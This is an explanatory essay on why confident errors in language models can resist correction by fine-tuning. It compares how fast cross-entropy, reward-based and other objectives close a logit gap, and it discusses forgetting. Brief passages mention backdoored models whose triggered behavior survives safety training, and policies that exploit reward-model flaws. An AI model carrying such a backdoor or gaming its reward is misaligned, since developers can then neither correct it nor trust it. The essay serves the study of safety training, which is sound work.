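# Why confidently wrong model behaviors can resist correction by fine-tuning

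## What it means for a model to be confidently wrong

A large language model is a neural network that generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict the next token across a very large body of text. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on far less data so that it follows instructions, gets facts right and refuses dangerous requests. Some errors and unwanted behaviors survive fine-tuning, and a common explanation is that the model is too certain of them for training to correct them.

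The explanation is that a model's confidence in a wrong answer weakens the training signal that could correct it. A model gives every possible next token a raw score, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If a wrong answer scores far above all the others, it takes nearly all the probability, and the softmax is saturated, meaning that modest changes in the scores hardly alter the probabilities. Training makes only modest changes at each step. It follows a gradient, which gives the direction in which to adjust the model's weights and how strongly the training objective responds to the adjustment. Where the probabilities barely respond, the gradient is close to zero and the weights barely move. Training therefore corrects confident errors more slowly than hesitant ones, so safety training should fail when a model has settled firmly on misbehavior, which is when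 developers most need it to work.

LibreTexts' *The cross-entropy cost function* describes a single artificial neuron that should output 0 but starts at 0.98. Under a squared-error objective, its output hardly changes for about the first 150 rounds of training, while a neuron that starts at 0.82 learns right away. The chapter treats this as a defect of squared error and goes on to replace that objective. *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (Garg, Tosatto and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar problem in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards. When a learner has put most of its probability on inferior actions, the usual estimate of its gradient is near zero on average and hardly varies from sample to sample. The learner therefore has neither a useful average gradient nor enough random variation to move it away from those actions. The paper lists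 pretraining on one task before training on another as one way a learner can get into this state, and developers build language models this way.

Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, add that the escape can take exponentially long, because trying poor alternatives reinforces the entrenched choice and can at first make the best one less likely. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, apply the argument to language models. As one outcome approaches certainty, the gradient shrinks in proportion to the probability left on the others. None of these works is about safety training, so going from a trapped learner to misbehavior that survives safety training is an extrapolation. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) come closest to stating it directly in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*,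 where they warn that gradients can vanish when developers try to reverse a behavior the model already has.

### From scores to probabilities

A model asked for the capital of Australia might answer Sydney, when the capital is Canberra. Such errors are common enough to have their own benchmark, TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) notes that models inherit these misconceptions and assert them confidently.

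The raw scores are called logits. To turn them into probabilities, the softmax exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of all the exponentials:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

*Softmax Regression*, a textbook chapter, gives an example with three options whose logits are 1.0, 2.2 and 0.3 and whose probabilities are 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between logits matter. The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. For the Australian question, the relevant difference is the logit gap *g*, the logit of "Sydney" minus the logit of "Canberra". If those two are the only serious candidates, the probability of Canberra is 1/(1 + e^g). The last column of the table below shows how much the probability of Sydney drops when training narrows the gap by one.

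| Logit gap *g* | P(Sydney) | P(Canberra) | Drop in P(Sydney) if *g* falls by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.047 | 0.072 |
| 5 | 0.9933 | 0.0067 | 0.011 |
| 10 | 0.999955 | 0.000045 | 0.00008 |

At a gap of 10, the model would answer Canberra about once in 22,000 tries, and closing a tenth of the gap would make no difference a user could notice. This state is called saturation. It has no sharp boundary, but a gap of 10 is well inside it and a gap of 1 is well outside.

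The saturation argument applies to a wrong answer or unwanted behavior to which the model gives nearly all its probability. Papers on "overconfident errors" often use the term more loosely. *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts any wrong answer whose probability passes a threshold, set at 0.5 in its experiments. A wrong answer at 0.55 with a single rival has a logit gap of only 0.2, so it isn't saturated. *Overconfident Errors Need Stronger Correction* (Xu, Sang and colleagues, 2026) calls a wrong answer overconfident if training has made it more probable than it was in an earlier copy of the model. That includes an answer that has risen from one in a million to one in a thousand, though users will almost never see it. If "Sydney" were at 0.99995 both before and after training, Xu and colleagues would class it with harmless random deviations.

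### How fine-tuning acts on the probabilities

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers write or collect the answers they want and train the model to reproduce them, whether or not the model would ever have produced them itself. Training minimizes the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to each token of the example. If the example answer is "Canberra" and the model gives it a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69. At a logit gap of 10, the loss is 10.

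Reinforcement learning trains a model on answers it produces itself. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a loop in which the model, called the policy, samples complete answers to a prompt. These answers, called rollouts, are scored, and an optimizer uses the scores to adjust the weights. A policy gradient method makes a rollout more likely if it scored well and less likely if it scored badly, in proportion to its advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward for that prompt.

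One widely used version, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples a group of rollouts for the same prompt and computes each rollout's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the rollout's reward, then dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the model answers the Australian question eight times. Seven rollouts name Sydney and earn 0, and one names Canberra and earns 1. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the Canberra rollout has an advantage of about +2.6 and each Sydney rollout has an advantage of about −0.38. The reward spread for a prompt is the standard deviation of the reward over all the answers the model would give to that prompt.

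The score can come from a program that checks the answer, or from a second model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) it comes from a reward model, which developers train on people's judgments of which answers are better. Because a policy can learn to exploit the flaws of a reward model, RLHF also keeps a reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage, and penalizes departures from it. For a prompt *x* and an answer *y*, the policy in effect maximizes

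$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where *r* is the reward, π and π_ref are the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give to the answer, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, hence the usual name, KL penalty. If the model already answered Sydney before RLHF began, so does the reference model. As Lambert points out, the penalty has become less common in training that relies on checkable answers, and many reasoning pipelines switch it off entirely.

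Direct preference optimization (DPO) doesn't use a separate reward model. Developers supply pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. DPO measures both probabilities against those of the reference model, so an implicit version of the KL constraint remains.

Safety fine-tuning is defined by its purpose and can use any of these methods. Developers choose prompts that tend to bring out an unwanted behavior, then train the model to give a response they prefer, such as a refusal or an honest answer.

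### Three things called confidence

Researchers measure a model's confidence in several ways, which can give different results for the same answer. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) sorts these methods into reading the model's probabilities, checking whether repeated answers agree, and asking the model to state its confidence. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) uses the same division but separates stated percentages from hedges like "probably".

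The softmax produces a probability for each possible next token. These probabilities are easy to read on a multiple-choice question. Terranova and colleagues take them at the answer letter's position and rescale them over the four options. Longer answers are harder, because the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, point out that this product shrinks exponentially with length. If every token has a probability of 0.99, a text of 100 tokens has a probability of 0.37, and one of 500 tokens has a probability of less than 0.01.

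If we ask the Sydney model for a paragraph on Australian government, even its most likely paragraph may appear in barely a third of the samples, with the rest spread over an enormous number of variants. The model looks uncertain if we judge it by the probability of any single text, even though every variant may put the parliament in Sydney.

We can measure a model's confidence in a behavior by the share of its sampled answers that show it. Kuhn and colleagues give the example of a model asked for the capital of France. It gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. No single wording gets more than half, but the two that mean Paris total 0.9. To group samples by meaning, Kuhn and colleagues use a second model to check whether each answer implies the other. For a behavior such as naming Sydney as the capital of Australia, searching the samples for that claim would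 often be enough.

The share of replies that make the false claim can be higher or lower than the token probability. Suppose the Sydney model opens its reply with "Sydney" at 0.4, "The" at 0.3, "It" at 0.2 and "Australia" at 0.1, and all four openings lead to the same false claim. No first token has a probability above 0.4, yet the error appears every time. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) allows for a model that is consistently wrong while giving low probability to its own output. The reverse happens when a text contains 99 tokens at 0.99 and the token that names the city is at 0.5. The average probability per token (the geometric mean, used to compare texts of different lengths) is then 0.98, although the model names Sydney only half the time. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists this kind of length-normalized score, single-token probabilities and whole-sequence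 likelihoods as forms of token confidence, so two authors who report "token confidence" may have measured different things.

The share also depends on the sampling temperature, because dividing all logits by a temperature below 1 sharpens the distribution. With a logit gap of 2, the model answers Sydney 88 percent of the time at temperature 1 and 98 percent at temperature 0.5, with no change to its weights.

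Stated confidence is what the model writes when a user asks how sure it is, or when it hedges unprompted. It may give a percentage, choose a phrase, or rate an answer it is given. The model generates this text from the same softmax as everything else it writes. A model can write "probably Sydney, about 60 percent" in all of 100 samples, so that its stated confidence is 0.6 while the share of samples that answer Sydney is 1. Phrases are also hard to convert into numbers. When Terranova and colleagues asked native speakers for the lowest and highest confidence that an English expression conveyed, the range was on average 23 percentage points wide. Calibration is how closely any of these measures matches how often the model is right.

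Stated confidence is irrelevant to the saturation argument, because the gradient on "Sydney" depends on the probability of "Sydney" and not on a nearby adverb. The other two kinds of confidence both matter, and the argument's proponents do not all use the same one. Garg and colleagues write about the probability of a single action, which in a language model could be one token or one complete text. Arora and colleagues write about outcomes such as success and error. Many different texts can have the same outcome, so their version concerns the share of outputs with that outcome. Razin and colleagues doubt that near-certainty about whole outputs is much of a problem in language models, since their output distributions are not close to deterministic except in extreme cases. That is plausible for complete texts, but it leaves open whether a model could be nearly certain to make the same mistake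 in all of them.

### Three things called resistance

"Resists correction" is at least as loose a phrase, and the verdict on the saturation argument depends on which meaning one has in mind.

Resistance to correction can mean that the model's answers to the training prompts change slowly. For example, the model might still say that Australia's capital is Sydney after developers have trained it on that question for thousands of steps.

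Resistance to correction can mean that fine-tuning fixes the behavior on only a narrow set of inputs. A model trained to answer that Canberra is the capital of Australia may get the training question right but still send tourists to Sydney to visit the national parliament, or still give the old answer in French. A backdoor is an extreme case, in which someone has trained the model to show a behavior only when the input contains a particular trigger. If the safety data never contain that trigger, training may leave the behavior unchanged.

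Resisting correction can also mean that the error returns after fine-tuning seems to have fixed it. For example, a model might learn to answer "Canberra" in every context when asked for Australia's capital, then go back to answering "Sydney" after a later round of fine-tuning on unrelated customer-service transcripts.

A weak gradient predicts that fine-tuning will change a behavior slowly, but it does much less to explain why a change is narrow. If the behavior changed on the training prompts and persisted elsewhere, the gradient on those prompts must have been strong enough. If the Sydney persona survives only in French, the more likely reason is that the correction did not extend to French prompts, which could also happen in a model with no saturation. With a backdoor, the safety data may contain no examples of the behavior to correct, which is a different problem from having examples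 that produce a weak gradient.

Relapse is less clear-cut. A defender of the argument could say that training starts from such a large gap that it stops soon after the right answer takes the lead. If training moves the logit gap from +10 to −2, the model answers Canberra 88 percent of the time and the developers may well be satisfied, but a later shift of only 3 back toward Sydney raises that answer to 73 percent. The original confidence would then matter even though the first correction succeeded. Testing this would require measuring the gap before and after the correction and checking whether the errors that came back were the ones training had only just reversed.

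## How fast different losses reverse a confident error

The saturation argument predicts slow correction, and for a small enough model we can calculate how slow. Suppose a model has only two possible answers to the Australian question, Sydney and Canberra, and training can change each answer's logit freely, without going through weights shared with other questions. The gap *g*, Sydney's logit minus Canberra's, then describes the model completely. Canberra has probability p = 1/(1 + e^g), and Sydney has probability 1 − p.

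Gradient descent moves each logit at a speed equal to the slope of the training objective with respect to that logit. We treat this movement as continuous, which simplifies the math and closely approximates ordinary training when the steps are small. At a learning rate of 0.01, one unit of time is 100 steps. For each objective, we calculate how long the gap between the two answers' logits takes to shrink to 0, where the answers are equally likely.

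### Five objectives and one gap

Supervised fine-tuning on the answer "Canberra" minimizes −ln p. The slope of this loss is −(1 − p) for the Canberra logit and 1 − p for the Sydney logit. One logit therefore rises and the other falls, each at speed 1 − p, and the gap closes at 2(1 − p). When the model is almost sure of Sydney, 1 − p is almost 1, so the gap closes at nearly its top speed of 2. Each small piece of the gap takes a time equal to its length divided by the speed at that point. Adding up the pieces gives

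$$T = \int_0^g \frac{1+e^{-u}}{2}\,du = \frac{g+1-e^{-g}}{2}$$

A gap of 10 takes 5.5 units of time to close. The loss depends on ln p, whose slope is the slope of p divided by p. The saturation argument is correct that the softmax is flat here, so p barely responds to the logits, but dividing by a tiny p cancels that flatness.

Now suppose the model earns a reward of 1 for Canberra and 0 for Sydney, and training maximizes the average reward, which is simply p. There is no logarithm, so nothing cancels the flatness. The slope of p is p(1 − p) for the Canberra logit and the negative of that for the Sydney logit. The gap closes at 2p(1 − p), and the time is

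$$T = \int_0^g (1+\cosh u)\,du = g+\sinh g$$

For a large gap, sinh g is about half of e^g. A gap of 10 takes 11,023 units of time, about 2,000 times as long as under cross-entropy.

GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the reward, which in this model is √(p(1 − p)). Near saturation the standard deviation is small, so the division strengthens the signal. The gap then closes at a rate of 2√(p(1 − p)), and the time to close it grows as e^(g/2) instead of e^g.

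Squared error compares the two probabilities with targets of 1 for Canberra and 0 for Sydney. Each probability misses its target by 1 − p, so the loss, taken as half the sum of the squared misses, is (1 − p)². The slope of this loss includes the slope of p as a factor, and the gap closes at a rate of 4p(1 − p)².

Developers can also train the model away from the wrong answer by minimizing ln(1 − p), the log-probability of Sydney. The gap then closes at a rate of 2p, which is slowest when the model is most confident in Sydney and increases only as Canberra gains probability.

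| Training objective | Speed at which the gap closes | Time until the answers are level | Time for g = 5 | Time for g = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy on the right answer | 2(1 − p) | (g + 1 − e^(−g))/2 | 3.0 | 5.5 |
| Expected reward | 2p(1 − p) | g + sinh g | 79 | 11,023 |
| Reward divided by its standard deviation | 2√(p(1 − p)) | 2 sinh(g/2) | 12 | 148 |
| Half the summed squared error on probabilities | 4p(1 − p)² | (e^g + 3g + 5/2 − 3e^(−g) − ½e^(−2g))/4 | 41 | 5,515 |
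| Lowering the log-probability of the wrong answer | 2p | (e^g + g − 1)/2 | 76 | 11,018 |

The exact times depend on arbitrary choices of scale. For example, using rewards of 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0 would halve all the times in the expected-reward row. These choices don't affect how fast the times grow with the gap. Increasing the gap from 5 to 10 multiplies the time by 1.8 under cross-entropy, by 12 under the normalized reward, and by more than 130 under each of the other three losses.

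Progress under the slow objectives is also very uneven. Under expected reward, narrowing the gap from 10 to 9 takes 6,963 of the 11,023 units of time and raises the probability of Canberra only from 0.000045 to 0.00012. That probability stays below 1 percent until the last 54 units. A developer who tracked only the share of right answers would see a flat line for almost the whole run, then a sudden correction. A flat line is therefore poor evidence that training has no effect, although few developers would train long enough to see the correction.

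### Why rewards act so slowly

The expected-reward gradient is exactly p times the cross-entropy gradient, because the slope of p is p times the slope of ln p. In reinforcement learning, this factor of p is how often the model produces the right answer on its own.

In the update that Garg and colleagues give for a single sampled answer, each logit changes in proportion to the advantage times a difference: 1 if the model sampled that answer, or 0 if it did not, minus the answer's probability. At a gap of 10, sampling "Sydney" gives differences of 0.000045 for Sydney and −0.000045 for Canberra, so the logits hardly move whatever the reward. Sampling "Canberra" gives differences of almost 1 for Canberra and −1 for Sydney, so with an advantage of 1 the gap falls by nearly twice the learning rate. Supervised fine-tuning reduces the gap by the same amount at every step, but here the reduction happens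 only when the model samples Canberra, about once in 22,000 tries.

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses the gradient of each objective as the slope of p multiplied by a weight that depends only on p. The weight is 1 for expected reward, 1/√(p(1 − p)) for GRPO and 1/p for cross-entropy. At a gap of 10, these weights are 1, 148 and 22,027. The other two objectives in the table fit the same form. Squared error has a weight of 2(1 − p), which never exceeds 2, and lowering the wrong answer has a weight of 1/(1 − p), which is close to 1 when p is small, so neither weight is large enough to offset the small slope of p where the softmax is flat.

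*What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) describes the same family by what each method maximizes. REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method, maximizes p. Rejection sampling, which fine-tunes a model only on its own correct answers, maximizes something close to ln p. GRPO maximizes something close to the arcsine of √p. All three functions rise with p, so they have the same optimum for a single question, and Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer one to another. They liken choosing between GRPO and REINFORCE to choosing between two standard classification losses, where the better option varies by task.

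That is a fair view of where training ends up, but Davis and Recht add that the choice of loss may affect how optimization proceeds. The effect is large for a confident error. Cross-entropy and expected reward both eventually lead the model to answer Canberra, but cross-entropy takes 5.5 units of time to reach even odds, while expected reward takes 11,023.

The figure of 148 for the normalized reward is optimistic because it is calculated from the true standard deviation. GRPO estimates the standard deviation from a small group of rollouts, and at a gap of 10 nearly all groups of eight contain no right answer. Davis and Recht's formula for finite groups gives a weight of √7, or about 2.6, for a group of eight when p is close to zero. With that weight, closing a gap of 10 takes about 4,200 units of time. Most of the benefit in the table therefore disappears at realistic group sizes, though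 only for errors as confident as this one. At a gap of 2, where the model answers Canberra 12 percent of the time, most groups of eight contain a right answer.

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* proposes MaxRL, a method that gets closer to cross-entropy. It averages the gradient over only the successful rollouts, whereas REINFORCE averages over all of them. The weight gets closer to 1/p with more rollouts per prompt but can't exceed the number of rollouts. With 128 rollouts and a gap of 10, the weight is about 128, roughly 170 times smaller than cross-entropy's.

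The same paper compares the objectives on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, where one can train the same network either on the labels directly or on a reward of 1 for a correct guess. Cross-entropy improved the network steadily. REINFORCE started with low success rates and made no meaningful progress, even with a very large number of samples per image. MaxRL learned from the same rare successes as REINFORCE and, with enough rollouts, closely tracked cross-entropy. This supports the calculation about small p, but it doesn't test confident errors, since a network that spreads its guesses over many categories also has a low success rate.

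### How cross-entropy replaced squared error

Neural-network researchers encountered the same factor of p in the 1980s, when squared error was the traditional objective. A network's output unit typically used the logistic function, which turns a score into a number between 0 and 1 in the same way as a softmax over two options. The slope of that function is p(1 − p), and the gradient of squared error is proportional to the size of the mistake times this slope. This is why the neuron in the LibreTexts chapter learned slowly. *Deep Neural Networks* (Bochman, 2017), a set of notes on a course by Geoffrey Hinton, gives a more extreme case in which a logistic unit should output 1 but outputs 0.00000001. Squared error gives this unit almost no gradient, while the slope of the cross-entropy loss is almost exactly −1.

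Baum and Wilczek (1987), in *Supervised Learning of Probability Distributions by Neural Networks*, proposed treating the units' values as probabilities and following the gradient of the log-likelihood "rather than the 'error'". They expected this to make learning more efficient. Solla, Levin and Fleisher (1988), in *Accelerated Learning in Layered Neural Networks*, tested the idea in simulations of the contiguity problem, a pattern-recognition task. They replaced squared error with relative entropy, which has the same gradient as cross-entropy when the targets are fixed, and learning times fell markedly. They attributed the improvement to the steepness of the new error landscape.

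The problem came from pairing squared error with an output that saturates. If we applied squared error directly to the two logits, with targets of 1 and 0, the signal would grow with the size of the mistake. A gap of 10 would close in ln 11, or about 2.4, units of time, faster than under cross-entropy.

Cross-entropy is now the standard loss for training language models on text, so supervised fine-tuning avoids the saturation problem. Training on rewards brings the problem back, because the average reward depends on p and not on its logarithm. The saturation argument can therefore be correct about one stage of a model's training and wrong about another, even though both use the same network and softmax.

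### What entrenchment costs

The calculation so far takes the gap as given, but a model has to acquire a gap of 10 somehow. Suppose it does so by reading text that names Sydney as the capital, with cross-entropy as the loss. Starting from even odds, the gap grows at 2p, or twice the probability still left on Canberra. Growth slows as the model becomes surer, and after a time *t* the gap satisfies

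$$t = \frac{e^g+g-1}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad g \approx \ln(2t)$$

Reaching a gap of 5 takes 76 units of time, and reaching 10 takes 11,018. Doubling the training time adds only about 0.7 to the gap.

Substituting this gap into the reversal formulas gives the number of steps each loss takes to reverse an error learned over t steps. Cross-entropy on the right answer takes about (ln(2t) + 1)/2 steps, the idealized normalized reward about √(2t), squared error about t/2, and expected reward about t. Lowering the log-probability of the wrong answer takes exactly t steps, because each step undoes one step of the original training.

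After a model has trained on the wrong answer for a million units of time, the gap between the wrong and right answers is about 14.5. Cross-entropy closes this gap in about 8 units, the normalized reward in about 1,400, squared error in about 500,000 and expected reward in about a million. If the wrong training had lasted a thousand times longer, cross-entropy would need only about 3.5 more units, while expected reward would need a thousand times as many. Because supervised fine-tuning uses cross-entropy, how long a model trained on the wrong answer has little effect on how long the correction takes.

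Cross-entropy training can also work against the developer, because it reverses a confident correct answer as quickly as a confident error. A model just as sure of Canberra needs only the same 5.5 units of this training on "Sydney" to reach even odds.

The slow growth of the gap is a known property of cross-entropy training. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) prove that when gradient descent trains a linear classifier on separable data, the weights grow in proportion to ln t while the loss falls as 1/t. Data is separable if some setting of the weights classifies all of it correctly. A classifier can always lower its loss on such data by enlarging its weights, so the weights keep growing. In the two-answer model, the gap is likewise about ln(2t) and the loss about 1/(2t). The result covers logistic regression and softmax classifiers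 with more than two classes, but assumes that the objective doesn't penalize large weights.

They also show how a model can become confident in an error without ever training on the wrong answer. A classifier that fits its training data perfectly can still misclassify new examples. As its weights keep growing, it becomes surer of every prediction, including the wrong ones, so its loss on validation examples that it keeps getting wrong rises as ln t.

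Soudry and colleagues illustrate this with a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. Between the 50th and the 4,000th pass through the training data, its error rate on validation pictures fell from 12.4 to 8.9 percent, but its average validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18. If the misclassified pictures had accounted for all of that loss, their average loss would have risen from about 4 to about 13. Correctly classified pictures contribute to the loss too, so both figures are too high, but they suggest that 80 times as much training roughly tripled the loss on the remaining errors. Ordinary training can therefore produce gaps of around 10, but much larger gaps take disproportionately more training.

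Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2022) prove a similar result for reinforcement learning in discrete steps in *Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms*. They take a learner with two actions, apply *n* updates that favor the first action, then reverse the rewards and count the updates needed to return the learner to its starting point. Policy gradient needs at least *n* updates. An update that applies cross-entropy to whichever action currently looks best needs at most 2 + ln(1 + 2ηn)/η, where η is the learning rate. With a learning rate of 1 and 10,000 updates to undo, that is at most 12 updates.

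In their setting, each method reverses the effects of its own earlier training, whereas above, cross-entropy did all the earlier training. The difference hardly matters, because a long run of expected-reward training toward Sydney also produces a gap of about ln(2t).

A falling learning rate makes correction harder, because the correction comes later and so uses smaller updates. Laroche and Tachet des Combes make the learning rate inversely proportional to the square root of time. Policy gradient then needs close to 3*n* steps to undo *n* earlier steps. To undo 10,000 steps, it needs at least 29,601, while cross-entropy needs no more than about 1,450 if the learning rate starts at 1.

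Their experiments suggest that fast unlearning is an advantage only if the training signal reliably identifies the right answer. In one task, an agent can leave a path early for a quick reward or follow it to the end for a larger one. Agents tend to learn the quick option first and then have to unlearn it, which took much longer with policy gradient than with cross-entropy. In randomly generated, highly stochastic environments, however, the cross-entropy updates did worst unless the agents also learned from a lot of exploratory experience. The agents' estimates of the best action kept changing, and cross-entropy followed them too readily.

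### What the model leaves out

Real questions have more than two possible answers. If Melbourne is also a candidate, lowering Sydney's probability may raise Melbourne's instead of Canberra's. In the two-answer model, every objective raises the probability of the right answer, so the times it predicts are a best case for methods that never show the language model the right answer.

Real networks also can't adjust each logit independently, because the weights that produce "Sydney" here also produce answers to countless other questions. The ratio between the gradients of the two main objectives stays the same, because the gradient of p is p times the gradient of ln p in any network. If a question has a single right answer, the expected-reward gradient at a gap of 10 is 22,000 times smaller than the cross-entropy gradient, however the network computes its logits. The free-logit model doesn't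 determine how far the gap moves for a gradient of a given size, or how other training examples affect it. Training on questions about the Australian parliament might raise the probability of Canberra here, and the gap could then shrink even though this question's own reward contributes almost nothing.

The closest evidence from networks with shared weights comes from Razin and colleagues. They first do a calculation like the one above for linear models whose training inputs don't interfere with one another. Reward training takes time at least on the order of 1/s², where s is the initial standard deviation of the reward, while supervised fine-tuning takes time at most on the order of ln(1/s). In the two-answer model, s² is about e^(−g), so these bounds become e^g and g/2, consistent with the table.

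They then tested three neural networks: a small one that reads handwritten digits, a larger one that classifies pictures, and a small language model that rates how similar two sentences are. Each training input first had several labels, and each network learned to spread its probability over them. The researchers then declared a single label correct, which for some inputs was one the network had not learned to give. Supervised fine-tuning quickly taught the networks these new labels. Reward training failed to do so in a reasonable time, even though it used the exact average gradient and so did not depend on sampling the correct label. The networks started with their probability spread over several wrong labels rather than concentrated on one, so the experiment confirms the effect of a near-zero p but does not fully reproduce a confident error.

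The optimizer also affects how fast the gap changes. Developers usually train language models with Adam or a similar method, which rescales gradients according to their recent size. If the Australian question were the only training example, an optimizer that rescaled every gradient to the same length would close the gap at the same constant speed under every objective, so the differences in the table would disappear. Such an optimizer could also widen the gap much faster than ln(2t) during the original training. Soudry and colleagues note that normalizing the gradient can greatly speed up convergence, and that Adam can arrive at a different classifier from plain gradient descent. The number of steps a model has trained on an error is therefore only a rough guide to the size of the gap.

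Adam does not restore the balance between prompts, because developers train on many prompts at once and, as Razin and colleagues point out, Adam rescales the gradient of the whole batch. Under expected reward, the speed is 0.5 for a prompt on which the model is evenly split and 0.00009 for a confident error with a gap of 10, about 5,500 times smaller. Neither rescaling the batch nor raising the learning rate changes that ratio. Under cross-entropy, the confident error has the higher speed, 2 compared with 1 for the evenly split prompt.

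## Correcting the model by showing it the right answer

Supervised fine-tuning makes a larger correction when the example token is less probable, as *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) also points out, so it avoids the saturation problem. But a large correction may damage other things the model has learned, or change the answer only in contexts that resemble the training examples.

### What a strong correction can damage

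Fine-tuning a model on one subject often makes it worse at others, which is called catastrophic forgetting. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to tokens it calls confident conflicts. For each token in an example answer, the paper measures the probability the model gave that token and the entropy of the model's whole distribution at that position. In a confident conflict both are low, which means the model gave nearly all the probability to a few other tokens, as the Sydney model does when the example answer is "Canberra". Such tokens are rare in text sampled from the model itself, but example answers written by people or other models contain many of them.

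In a pilot experiment, Diao and colleagues ignored the loss on every token that ranked in the lowest 15 percent on both measures. Forgetting nearly disappeared. Because a hard cutoff throws away training data, they then replaced it with a weight:

$$L = -\sum_t \frac{H_t}{\ln 20}\,\ln p_t$$

Here *p_t* is the probability of the example token and *H_t* is the entropy over the 20 most likely tokens, which can't exceed ln 20. The example token keeps its full weight when those 20 tokens are equally likely, and its weight falls almost to zero when one of them has nearly all the probability.

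The main experiments used 19,000 math problems with answers written by a larger model and checked by the researchers. The researchers measured math ability on three benchmarks and general ability on three others: MMLU (knowledge of 57 subjects), IFEval (following precise instructions) and CLUEWSC (working out what Chinese pronouns refer to).

| Model | Math score before | Math after SFT | Math after entropy-weighted SFT | General score change, SFT | General score change, entropy-weighted SFT |
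|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 68.3 | 69.4 | 69.3 | −4.6 | −1.0 |
| GLM4-9B | 34.5 | 40.1 | 39.4 | −6.0 | −3.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 43.8 | 66.5 | 65.5 | −3.2 | −1.1 |

The new loss kept nearly all of the math gain and reduced the forgetting in every case. It also worked outside math. When the researchers trained 4-billion-parameter models on medical questions and on the use of software tools, ordinary fine-tuning lowered general ability by 4.8 and 6.3 points, respectively, while the new loss lowered it by 1.6 and 3.6.

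The losses vary a lot by model and benchmark, though. Most of Qwen3-4B's average loss of 4.6 points comes from the Chinese pronoun benchmark, where its score fell from 85.2 to 74.5. It lost only 0.6 points on MMLU and 1.5 on IFEval. The 32-billion-parameter model improved slightly on the pronoun benchmark but lost 7.2 points on MMLU.

Diao and colleagues attribute the damage to the size of the gradient, which they describe as very large at a confident conflict and gentler where the model is unsure. The gradient over the logits only partly supports this. Its length is about 1.4 if one wrong token holds all the probability and about 0.97 if 20 tokens share it equally, so at any one step the gradient is less than one and a half times as large at the conflict. The total correction needed differs much more. At a logit gap of 10, the right answer's probability must grow by a factor of 22,000 relative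 to the wrong one's before the two are equal, whereas with an even split they start equal. If confident conflicts do cause the forgetting, the length of the correction probably contributes more than the size of the gradient at any single step.

Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues (2025), in *In Praise of Stubbornness*, isolated the effect of contradiction more directly. They taught small language models 2,000 facts and then 1,000 more. When the later facts were new to the models, accuracy on the original 2,000 stayed at about 93 percent under ordinary fine-tuning. When the researchers instead contradicted facts the models had already learned, accuracy on unrelated facts fell below 60 percent, even when they changed only 10 to 100 facts.

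Under full fine-tuning, the contradicting facts took twice as many passes through the data to learn as new ones. This modest delay is consistent with the slow growth of cross-entropy's reversal time, but it complicates the comparison because the extra passes could have caused some of the loss of unrelated facts. Clemente and colleagues also used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, with identical settings for both kinds of fact. The models struggled to learn the contradicting facts and still lost the unrelated ones, so longer training can't be the whole explanation.

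Both studies provide limited evidence about correcting real errors. Diao and colleagues' confident conflicts were largely names such as "Jayden", rare technical terms and noise, so we can learn little from them about how much damage fixing a misconception would do to a model. Clemente and colleagues did reverse beliefs, but ones they had recently trained into GPT-2 and GPT-J-6B, which are small and old by current standards.

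### Losses that protect confident errors

The entropy weight protects well against bad examples. If a training answer contains a typo, or uses "thus" where the model would have written "so", overriding a near-certain prediction gains little. But the weight cannot distinguish a wrong model from a wrong example, because in both cases the training token has low probability and the model's prediction has low entropy.

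At a logit gap of 10, the Sydney model's entropy is 0.0005, so Diao and colleagues' loss would give "Canberra" a weight of 0.00017. This would reduce the correction to about 1/6,000 of its strength on the token that needs correcting. In the two-answer model, the time needed to make the answers equally likely rises from 5.5 units to about 3,350.

Diao and colleagues acknowledge this, advising against using their loss to correct outdated facts and warning that it can preserve a confident hallucination. One of their results also supports it. When they dropped the 15 percent of tokens with the lowest entropy, Qwen3-4B's math score fell to 65.6, below the 68.3 it had before training. Low-entropy tokens that the model already predicts correctly contribute almost no gradient, so the score probably fell because training no longer included the conflicts, where the model confidently predicts a different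 token. A developer who knows which examples are meant to correct errors would do better to train on those with plain cross-entropy and use the entropy weight for the rest.

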